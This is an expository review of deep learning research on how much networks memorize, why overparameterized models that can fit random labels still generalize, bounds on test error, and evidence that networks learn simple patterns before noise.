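Architectures often differ in how much they store because some are harder to train. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, which they attribute to a type of MLP layer in LLaMA and Mistral that is harder to train. Collins and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about recurrent networks.

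Capacity also depends much more on the number of weights than on the amount of computation. *Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their weights for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that running the same layers four or eight times, instead of once, did not change the number of stored bits. Recurrent networks gained some capacity from extra time steps, but each step added less than the one before.

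In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity is proportional to size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize every fact in a random list, using extensive tuning and up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, and they suggest that language models may be able to store much more than earlier estimates imply.

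But this result leaves out the embedding table, which stores a row of weights for each vocabulary item. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and for the longest list the table made up 99% of the parameters. When they count every parameter, capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure and below the one from Morris and colleagues, so it gives little reason to expect a much larger total capacity. The experiments do show how much tuning matters, because when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts.

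### How much of real data a model memorizes

A network's capacity for noise is an upper limit that researchers reach by training it only on noise and repeating the data many times. Real text is partly predictable, so a model can encode a training sentence in fewer bits either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model, which represents what anyone could predict from general knowledge of the language. They call the bits the model saves beyond the reference model "unintended memorization".

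On real text, unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached its capacity. With more text than that, memorization fell and the models got better at predicting new text. A plausible reason is that a model that can't store every text separately can lower its loss further only by learning patterns that many texts share. The 2025 paper calls this change "grokking", but the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word. Grokking usually means that a single network fits its training data first and generalizes much later, whereas this change appears between models trained on different amounts of text.

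This affects how well we can tell whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. Morris and colleagues found that the test's success depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset. The test works almost perfectly for a large model trained on little text, but falls to the level of guessing as the dataset grows. They fitted a curve to results from small models and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The curve predicted the test's success well where the test was nearly perfect or nearly useless, but overestimated it by several points in between.

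The test fails because the model can store very little about each passage. Suppose a model trains on 100 tokens per parameter and uses its entire capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter to store individual texts. It can then store an average of 0.036 bits per token, or 2.3 bits for a passage of 64 tokens. The effect of so little information on the loss is hard to detect because loss ordinarily varies from one passage to another.

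This is an average, and memorization is uneven. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that the more often a sequence is repeated in the training data, the more language models memorize it, and that larger models need fewer repetitions. A model can therefore reproduce some passages word for word even if the test fails on most of its training set.

Other data in the training set can also reduce how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful information as they did without the useless text. With a special marker in front of the useful text, they stored half as much.

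Fine-tuning can use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store over 4 million bits. After training on the correct answers, it held about 193 bits specific to those 2,000 examples. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for generating correct answers, the adapter reached about the same accuracy and held about 57 such bits.

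The result was different for information the model could not work out. In another task, Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the training data, each containing 6.6 bits. Training on the correct answers stored an average of 5.4 bits per code for codes that occurred four times. GRPO stored none, even for codes that occurred 64 times, because the model rarely or never guessed them and so almost never received a reward.

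## Why a network that can fit noise still generalizes

The random-label test showed that a network's size alone can't explain why it generalizes. Many settings of the small Inception's weights fit the true training labels exactly, but not all of them do well on new images. Someone could deliberately build a bad one by training the model to fit random labels on the test images too, as Zhang and colleagues point out for linear models. An explanation therefore has to cover why ordinary training finds a solution that does well on new images.

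### The training method picks one solution among many

Zhang and colleagues look for an answer in linear models, where the same puzzle arises and the mathematics is simple. A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the input features x, each multiplied by its weight in w. With more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of w usually fit the labels exactly. Suppose there is one training example, with features 2 and 1 and label 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit it, but for a new input with features 0 and 1 they predict 1, 0 and 5.

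If the weights start at zero, SGD always ends at (2, 1), the solution with the smallest norm (the length of w as a vector). The proof has three steps and uses a matrix X, whose rows are the training inputs, and a vector y, which holds the labels.

1. Each SGD step adds a multiple of one training input to w. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, w = Xᵀα.
2. An exact fit means Xw = y, so XXᵀα = y. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one α satisfies this.
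3. Any other exact fit has the form w + v, where Xv = 0. Then v·w = (Xv)·α = 0, so v is perpendicular to w and ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². No other exact fit can have a smaller norm.

In the example, the squared norms are 5, 6.25 and 25. A small norm is useful because it limits how fast predictions change as the input changes. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their predictions differ by at most ‖w‖ times D.

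The equation in step 2 uses the inputs only through their dot products. Kernel methods replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two images get further apart. Using the Gaussian kernel amounts to fitting a linear model with infinitely many features. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for MNIST in less than three minutes, using 30 gigabytes of similarity scores, one for every pair of training images. The resulting model fits every training label exactly and has a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its local stripes and edges, the error fell to 0.6%. Regularization improved neither result.

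On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel had a test error of 46% on raw pixels but 17% on the outputs of a convolutional layer with 32,000 random filters, which is close to the small Inception's 14.25%. Regularization lowered the kernel's error on these outputs slightly, to 15%.

The norm does not predict which model generalizes better, though. On MNIST, the solution for raw pixels has a norm of about 220, and the wavelet transform raises the norm to 390 but halves the error. A preference for small norms can select a solution for a given set of features, but it does not help choose the features. Zhang and colleagues consider this preference only a very small part of the explanation.

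The choice of solution also depends on the optimizer. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that in various settings Adam, a very common optimizer, favors the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the example above, this would be (1.67, 1.67).

Deep networks may not need SGD's bias toward certain solutions in order to generalize. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites an experiment in which gradient descent on the whole training set at once did nearly as well as SGD. In another, researchers drew weights at random until they found networks with low training loss, and these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson concludes that solutions that generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. The random-draw experiment is weaker evidence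 about large networks because the method is feasible only on small problems. The chance of fitting all the labels by luck shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows.

### Noise can hide in many weak directions

The minimum-norm solution fits wrong labels as exactly as right ones, but this doesn't always spoil its predictions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it doesn't. The paper calls a perfect fit to noisy labels benign if the model still predicts almost as well as the best possible one.

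Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001. The label depends on the strong features, plus random noise. Each example's weak features act as a fingerprint, since those of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's fingerprint to its weights. This changes the prediction for a new input by only about 1/316 of the noise (316 is the square root of 100,000). The 1,000 changes have random signs and partly cancel, so together they add about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error. Estimating the 10 strong weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about another 1%, as in ordinary regression.

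The general result has the same two parts. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its principal components. For the directions after the k-th, define two effective ranks:

rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small enough compared with n, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise adds an error of

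σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

up to constant factors, where σ² is the noise variance. The error is small if there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and far more weak directions than examples, with similar variances. The weak directions must also have a small total variance compared with n. Otherwise the model uses the fingerprints to fit the real pattern as well, and this part of the fit doesn't carry over to new inputs.

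This also explains why a larger model can be better. If there are exactly as many features as examples, all equally strong, only one solution fits the labels, and there are no spare features to absorb the noise. The error added by fitting the noise then stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance. With more features, many solutions fit the labels, and training determines which one the model learns. As a model grows, its test error follows the textbook U-shaped curve up to a peak, near the size where the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern in neural networks and several other models, and named it double descent.

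The theorem does not directly apply to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their weights, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that even these violate the proof's assumption that the components of the data are independent. For linear models, the result also depends on which norm training minimizes. Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting extends to many other norms but can fail when training minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. In that case, the added error can grow with the number of examples if the features are random signs.

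### Overfitting that costs some accuracy

Deep networks that fit noisy labels usually have higher test error as a result. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify methods by how their test error behaves as the training set grows without limit. They call overfitting benign if the error approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if it approaches the level of guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

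The nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, is a simple tempered method. Suppose there are two classes and someone flips 20% of the training labels. With enough data, the nearest example almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is wrong 20% of the time. The rule therefore gets 20% of new inputs wrong, and more data doesn't help.

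Mallinar and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles, flipped some labels, and trained a wide ResNet to fit the training data exactly. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and this increase persisted as they enlarged the training set. The networks were benign when they stopped training early, which is consistent with the finding that networks learn shared patterns before noise.

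These results are compatible with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which requires more weak directions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues instead keep the number of input features fixed while the number of examples grows, as when someone collects more photographs of the same size. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for a simple type of data, overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions increases.

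Regression with a Gaussian kernel and no regularization is in the catastrophic class. The same kind of kernel did very well on MNIST, but MNIST has few wrong labels, so that experiment showed only that fitting nearly clean labels exactly is harmless.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) explains the difference between these methods in terms of information. If a method fits all its labels, the trained model must store all the noise in them, so the amount stored can't distinguish benign from harmful overfitting. The methods differ in how much the noise affects predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this effect in bits, by training on many different samples and recording how much the prediction for the same new input varies.

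In the main example, the label depends on one feature with eight values, and the other 16 features are irrelevant. Random flips make 15% of the labels wrong. The 4,096 training labels contain about 2,400 bits of noise, and all five methods in the table fit these labels almost perfectly. The last column gives the test error beyond the unavoidable 15%, in percentage points.

| Method | Variation in predictions (bits) | Added test error |
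|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.642 | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 |

Nikolaou constructed the memorize-and-smooth method to show how harmless memorization can be. It stores all training examples and returns the stored label if an input matches one of them. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the relevant feature. None of the five methods is a neural network, so the table shows what an interpolating method can achieve, but not how closely a deep network resembles the best of them.

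### Bounds that depend on the solution found

VC and Rademacher bounds fail the random-label test because they treat all the classifiers a network could become alike. Another type of bound gives each classifier h a weight P(h), called its prior, before anyone looks at the data. The weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

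The proof divides the allowed chance of failure, δ, among the classifiers. For a single classifier chosen in advance, test error exceeds training error by more than √(log(1/ε) / 2n) with probability at most ε. Setting ε to δP(h) for each classifier h gives the formula above, and the chances of failure add up to at most δ.

The prior P can favor classifiers with short descriptions, so that a classifier h whose compressed file takes C bits has a log(1/P(h)) of at most C log 2 + 2 log C. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from single classifiers to probability distributions over them. These bounds can be tighter because a description can be shorter if many similar networks would do equally well.

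Wilson cites such a bound for a network with millions of parameters. The bound guarantees with 95% probability that the network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%. A bound this tight requires extreme compression. By the simpler formula above, a network that fits all 50,000 labels would have to be compressed to about 490 bytes to get the same guarantee, while the weights of the small Inception take up 6.6 million bytes at 32 bits each.

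These bounds correctly become vacuous when the labels are random. A network that reproduces the random CIFAR-10 labels needs a description of at least 166,000 bits on average, so the square root in the bound is about 1.07, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Wilson cites a similar result on MNIST, where a PAC-Bayes bound was informative for the real data and vacuous for noisy data.

The bounds do much worse at explaining benign overfitting. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped at random. Each label then carries 0.72 bits of noise, which a network must store to fit them all. The square root stays at 0.50 or more however many examples there are, which is no better than tossing a coin. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee even for a network that identifies the true class of every new image. Nikolaou argues more generally that bounds based on stored information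 can't distinguish benign from tempered overfitting.

Uniform convergence may work better here if it is applied to fewer solutions. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies it only to small-norm solutions of linear models. Under conditions on the data much like those of Bartlett and colleagues, this is enough to prove that the minimum-norm solution approaches the best possible error.

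### The case that nothing needed rethinking

Wilson argues that the 2016 result was never a mystery, because a model can be able to fit anything and still prefer simple functions. The example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power of x. Training minimizes

data loss + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest fit is a straight line. If they are pure noise, the model uses the higher powers and fits the noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, since it makes complicated functions expensive but does not forbid them.

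Wilson reports that a Gaussian process, a kernel method with a prior over functions, gives the same pattern of results as the networks on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. Wilson also cites evidence that larger networks often end up simpler after training, meaning they compress better, but calls the reason an open question.

Much of this is older than deep learning. Wilson traces double descent to at least 1989 and quotes a 1995 remark that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Bounds based on a prior are also decades old. Wilson therefore concludes that understanding deep learning has never required rethinking generalization.

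Zhang and colleagues had claimed that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these huge networks are simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure. But the earliest informative bounds Wilson cites for overparameterized networks date from 2017, and Wilson accepts that the versions for ordinary, deterministic networks became well known only later. Wilson is right that the theory available in 2016 could accommodate the random-label result, but it had not yet produced an informative bound for a modern network. Zhang and colleagues were also right that the measures they tested could not explain generalization.

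### What a preference for simplicity explains

Even if networks prefer simple functions, we still need a reason to think that simple functions predict well. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the newer explanations leave this step out. Classical learning theory has a theorem that supports a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. If a set of classifiers is simple, meaning that it can't fit arbitrary labels, then training error is a good guide to test error, whatever distribution the data come from. The theorem holds even if every classifier in the set is complicated.

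The newer explanations call a single function "simple" if it has a small norm or a short description. Both depend on how we write the function down. In the wavelet experiment, for example, changing the features raised the norm but lowered the error. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to good prediction the way the classical theorem does for sets of functions.

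Wilson relies on bounds that apply to single classifiers. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Whether they do depends on the data, and the bounds do not establish it. Wilson expects them to because real-world data also tend to have short descriptions. That is plausible for photographs, but it is an empirical claim, and much of the explanation depends on it.

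A preference for simplicity also doesn't fully protect a model from noisy labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) cites a proof by Manoj and Srebro that even the shortest program that fits a noisy training set shows tempered overfitting, meaning that it can predict much better than guessing but still does worse than the best possible predictor. The paper proves similar results for networks with binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits the labels and for a typical network that fits them.

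Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify a preference for simplicity. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they consider too sweeping to explain much. The second is to point to how people collect and sort data, since this may leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to study one kind of data at a time. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good at finding. They also cite experiments by Teney and colleagues, in which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks was close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

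## Evidence that simple patterns are learned before noise

Arpit and colleagues investigated whether a network's preference for simple functions shapes the order in which it learns, or shows only at the end of training. A network can fit noise only by memorizing it, so they recorded how networks behave on noise and checked whether networks trained on real data behave the same way. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used two kinds of noise, random labels and noise images. Most of the networks were MLPs with two layers of 4,096 units, trained on MNIST, or small AlexNets, trained on CIFAR-10.

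### How training on real data differs from training on noise

If a network memorized every example separately, all examples should be about equally hard. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP 100 times, for one epoch each time, with new initial weights and a new order of examples. They counted how many of the 100 networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If every example had a 50% chance of error, about 96% of the counts would fall between 40 and 60 by chance.

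For noise images, the counts varied about as much as they would by chance, so all the images seem to have been equally hard. On real data, the networks consistently got many examples right and others wrong. The easy ones presumably follow patterns that a network picks up within the first epoch. With random labels on real images, the counts varied less than on real data but more than they would by chance. Networks therefore seem to use some shared patterns even then, which fits Maennel and colleagues' finding that training on random labels can teach a network something about the images.

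The next experiment measured how much single examples matter. For each training example x, Arpit and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss Lₜ after t steps depends on the pixels of x:

gₓ = Σᵢ |∂Lₜ / ∂xᵢ|

They averaged this over the steps of training. The pixels affect later losses only through the weight updates, so the calculation has to backpropagate through the training steps. The experiment used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels.

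The Gini coefficient summarizes the results. It measures inequality, and is 0 if all examples matter equally and close to 1 if only one does. The coefficient was high on real data, where the loss was sensitive to only a few examples, and lower on random data, where the loss was sensitive to nearly all of them. The difference remained when each of the 1,000 examples had its own class, so that the network had to tell them all apart. This evidence is indirect, since an example can influence training without the network memorizing it.

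Arpit and colleagues also measured how many epochs a network needs to reach 100% training accuracy when noise replaces some of the images. Adding examples lengthened training, especially when many of the images were noise. A network needs little further learning to fit a new photograph that follows a known pattern, but it has to fit each noise image separately. Widening the layers shortened training, but this stopped helping at a smaller width on real data. The result for dataset size may not hold for random labels, where Attri and Guth later found the opposite.

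### The critical sample ratio

Arpit and colleagues also wanted to know whether the function a network computes becomes more complex during training. They measured complexity by how often a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, runs close to a real image. If f(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for image x, then x is a critical sample if there is an altered image x̂ such that

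argmax f(x̂) ≠ argmax f(x) and maxᵢ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r

An image is a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most r can change the predicted class. The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a set that are critical samples. They set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice.

The search for x̂ repeatedly moved the pixels a little in the direction that most changes the output, and added random noise to avoid getting stuck where the derivative is zero. The search can miss an x̂ that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. The definition doesn't use the true label, so a network that gives the same answer to every image has a ratio of zero, however often it is wrong.

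On CIFAR-10, the ratio for validation images rose gradually during training and then leveled off, whether the network trained on real data, random labels or noise images. It was much higher for both kinds of noise than for real data. By this measure, networks learn simple functions first and more complex ones later, and fitting noise requires more complex functions than fitting real data.

### The early peak in validation accuracy

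The experiments so far compare networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. The main result comes from networks trained on both at once. Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the training labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on validation images with correct labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell. The critical sample ratio rose sharply as the network began fitting the noise. More noise lowered both the peak and the final accuracy.

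With half of the CIFAR-10 labels randomized, a network that recognized every image correctly would match only about 55% of its training labels. To match the other 45%, it has to give wrong answers for those images. Some of these errors carry over to similar new images, so test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises.

Two later studies tracked how networks classified mislabeled images during training. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) randomized half of the CIFAR-100 labels. In both experiments, the networks at first assigned many mislabeled images to their true class, even though they were being trained on the wrong labels, and switched to the wrong labels only later.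 This is the most direct evidence that a network first applies what it has learned from other images and memorizes exceptions afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The two results are compatible because, with clean labels, the last examples a network fits are mostly hard but correctly labeled, so fitting them need not make it less accurate on new images. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes test error as stabilizing late in training while training error goes to zero. But when Stephenson and colleagues trained without regularization, test accuracy fell late in training even with the original labels, though less than with half of them randomized. Early stopping is therefore most useful when many labels are wrong, and several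 training methods for noisy data build on this.

### Dropout and other regularizers

If networks learn patterns first, it should be possible to hinder memorization without hindering the learning of patterns. Arpit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with six regularizers, including weight decay, dropout and random noise added to the images, each at many strengths. For each regularizer, they compared how well networks fitted random labels against the best validation accuracy that networks reached on the real data.

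Dropout was the most effective regularizer. It greatly reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of validation accuracy, especially when combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on images altered to change its answer. Zhang and colleagues used weight decay at its default strength, but Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths, so they could find settings that made a difference. They claim only that regularizers control the speed of memorization, and a network with dropout might still fit the random labels if it trained for longer.

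### Where in the network memorization happens

Stephenson and colleagues looked for memorization layer by layer, measuring how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using each layer's outputs. They measured this twice for the mislabeled images, once with the images grouped by true class and once by random label.

At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, as they did for test images. Groups of images that shared a random label were about as hard to separate as the theory allows. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the last layers separated the images by random label and mixed up the true classes.

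To check that the late layers were responsible, they reset a single layer of a fully trained VGG16 to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer recovered more than 90% of the accuracy of the best early-stopped network, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. The early layers' outputs settled early, but their weights took longer to settle than those of later layers.

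Baldock and colleagues measure the layer at which an image's predicted class is settled, which they call its prediction depth. At every layer, they find the 30 training images whose outputs are most similar to the image's own and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and continues to match in every later layer. An image has depth zero if the label already matches when they compare raw pixels and still matches in every layer. For a confusing or mislabeled image, the label may not match until the last layer.

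Images with low prediction depth were also learned earlier in training on average, in that the network's answer for them stopped changing sooner. This held for two convolutional networks and an MLP on four image datasets. The predictions of networks trained on different random subsets of the data also agreed more on these images.

However, an early answer can be wrong. Images of birds in flight against a blue sky had a low depth when the network had not trained on them, but the network classified them as airplanes. In other cases, later layers changed a correct early answer to a wrong one. For 100 CIFAR-10 images that were especially ambiguous to a network that had not trained on them, the vote at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time and the finished network only 25%. Baldock and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models and other tasks, but they tested only image classifiers.

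### Predictions that a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran and colleagues asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They used tasks with two classes, such as telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Let Y be the label, F the network's prediction and L the prediction of a linear classifier. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that the network's prediction reveals about the label. The conditional version, I(F; Y | L), is what it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The difference

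μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

When the networks first performed as well as the linear classifier, that classifier explained between 74% and 80% of their performance on the four tasks. Two classifiers with the same accuracy will agree on some examples by chance, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated the share for an imaginary classifier that is right equally often but makes its mistakes at random. It would explain between 2% and 52%. The gap was smallest on the digits, where the shares were 79% and 52%. The part explained by the linear classifier stayed about the same as the networks improved further, even after they had fitted every training label, so they added to what they had learned first rather than replacing it.

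The early network can still be nonlinear. A linear classifier agrees with most of its answers on the data, but the network's decision boundary can be far from straight elsewhere. The linear phase may also cover only a small part of what a network learns. On the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the best linear classifier was right only 58% of the time, while an 18-layer ResNet exceeded 90%. For the later phases, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the ResNet with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. These explained 68% to 72% of the ResNet's performance at the corresponding points, compared with 20% to 40% for classifiers with random mistakes. The phases with four and six layers were less distinct.

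### Class averages before finer statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, use the term distributional simplicity bias for a network's tendency to use simpler properties of the data first. The network starts with the mean image of each class. It then uses the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and later higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at a time.

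The study first shows this in a perceptron with one output, trained to separate two classes. Its weights initially point along m, the difference between the class means, then turn towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated features, whose variances are 1 and 4. The weights then move from the direction (1, 1) to (1, 0.25), which gives less weight to the noisier feature. In the study's example, each class fills a rectangle, and a straight line can separate the two classes perfectly. The perceptron finds this line only in the last stage, when higher-order statistics begin to influence the weights.

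To test deep networks, they built three imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest contained random images that matched each class's mean and covariances but had no other structure. The other two came from an older image generator and a better one. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each imitation and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the simplest imitation was as accurate as one trained on real images. The match lasted for about 1,000 steps with the older generator and 2,000 with the better one, or about five epochs at 128 images per step. Networks already trained on ImageNet stopped matching in the same order.

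In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on photographs altered to match the mean and covariances of another class. A network that ignored these statistics would still recognize the original class and almost never choose the new one. After 1,024 training steps on CIFAR-10, one type of network chose the new class for over 40% of the images.

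They also generated images with the correct statistics for a class and no further structure. Accuracy peaked first on images that had only the correct distribution for each separate pixel, and later and higher on images that also had the correct covariances. Both accuracies then fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing, as the networks came to rely on finer structure. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order in image generators that learn by removing noise.

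### Single words before word pairs

Belrose and colleagues prove that, in text, the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations correspond exactly to means, covariances and higher-order statistics. To test the order in which models learn these statistics, they used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published snapshots from throughout training. Some test texts consisted of tokens drawn at random according to their overall frequency, and in others each token depended only on the one before it.

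The models' loss reached a low point on the first kind of text before it did on the second, both between steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as it had for image classifiers, but unlike in image classifiers it later fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that by then the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. From about that stage on, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss did fall as it read further into each sequence.

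*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites two further results. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that, across model sizes and architectures, language models' predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single tokens, soon after with those of pairs, and then with those of triples. Chang and Bergen (2025) found a small part of the network that predicts each token from the previous one and forms early in training.

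### Different claims under one name

Researchers call all of these findings simplicity bias, but the results support at least two claims. The experiments with random labels show that networks learn patterns before noise. The work on data statistics and linear classifiers shows mainly that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. Covariances and higher-order statistics help a network classify new images, so they are not noise. A network could learn simple patterns before complex ones and still memorize some noise early.

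Studies also measure simplicity differently. The perceptron studied by Refinetti and colleagues uses increasingly complex statistics as it trains, but its decision boundary stays a straight line, so the function it computes never becomes more complex. They point out that a bias toward simple statistics does not directly imply a bias toward simple functions, or the reverse. Spectral bias is another version, in which networks learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary quickly. Biderman and colleagues note that neither spectral bias nor the bias toward simple statistics is simply a generalization of the other.

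In the networks Baldock and colleagues tested, test images with a lower prediction depth tended to lie further from the decision boundary, with a correlation of about −0.7. So, at least in these networks, the learned function is often simple around the images that the network learns early.

Biderman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, though they do not test it. Networks might favor patterns that are frequent in the training data rather than simple ones, and the frequent patterns may just happen to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data. Frequency clearly matters in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites evidence that how long language models take to learn facts about a person or thing depends on how often that person or thing appears in the data.

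Experiments with random labels can't show whether networks learn wrong labels late because they are exceptions to the simple patterns or because each is a one-off. The perceptron example counts against the plainest form of the objection, that networks first learn whatever is correct for the most examples. The perceptron first learns the difference between the means, which is correct for fewer examples than the line it learns last, and that line is correct for all of them.

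Parity is a more extreme case. Each input is a list of numbers that are 1 or −1, and the label is the product of some of them. This rule holds for every example, and a small network can represent it, but if the product has at least two factors, no single number is correlated with the label. In *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis sketches a proof that gradient-based training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the list. The frequency explanation could still account for this, because each particular combination of numbers is rare even though the rule is universal. Separating the two explanations in large models would require changing how often simple and complex patterns appear in the training data, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such experiments are usually too expensive to run at realistic scale.

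## Why gradient descent learns simple patterns first

Linear regression shows the basic mechanism, and the order in which gradient descent learns patterns follows from one line of algebra. Theorists have proved that networks with only linear layers learn in a similar order. For nonlinear networks, they have partial proofs and considerable experimental evidence.

### Linear regression

Take a linear model w·x trained with squared error, and let w* be the weights that fit the training set best. The derivative of the loss is Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the matrix of average products of the input features. Along a principal component of the inputs, multiplying by Σ means multiplying by a single number λ, the variance of the inputs in that direction. We can call λ the strength of the direction. Each step with learning rate η removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining error, so after t steps the share that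 remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, a shared pattern lies along a direction with λ = 1, and some label noise lies along a direction with λ = 0.01. Each step multiplies the error by 0.9 for the pattern and by 0.999 for the noise. After 50 steps, the model has learned 99.5% of the pattern and fitted 5% of the noise. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted 99% of the noise. A higher learning rate can't remove the gap, because it speeds up learning in both directions, and at rates above 2 the error along the pattern's direction grows.

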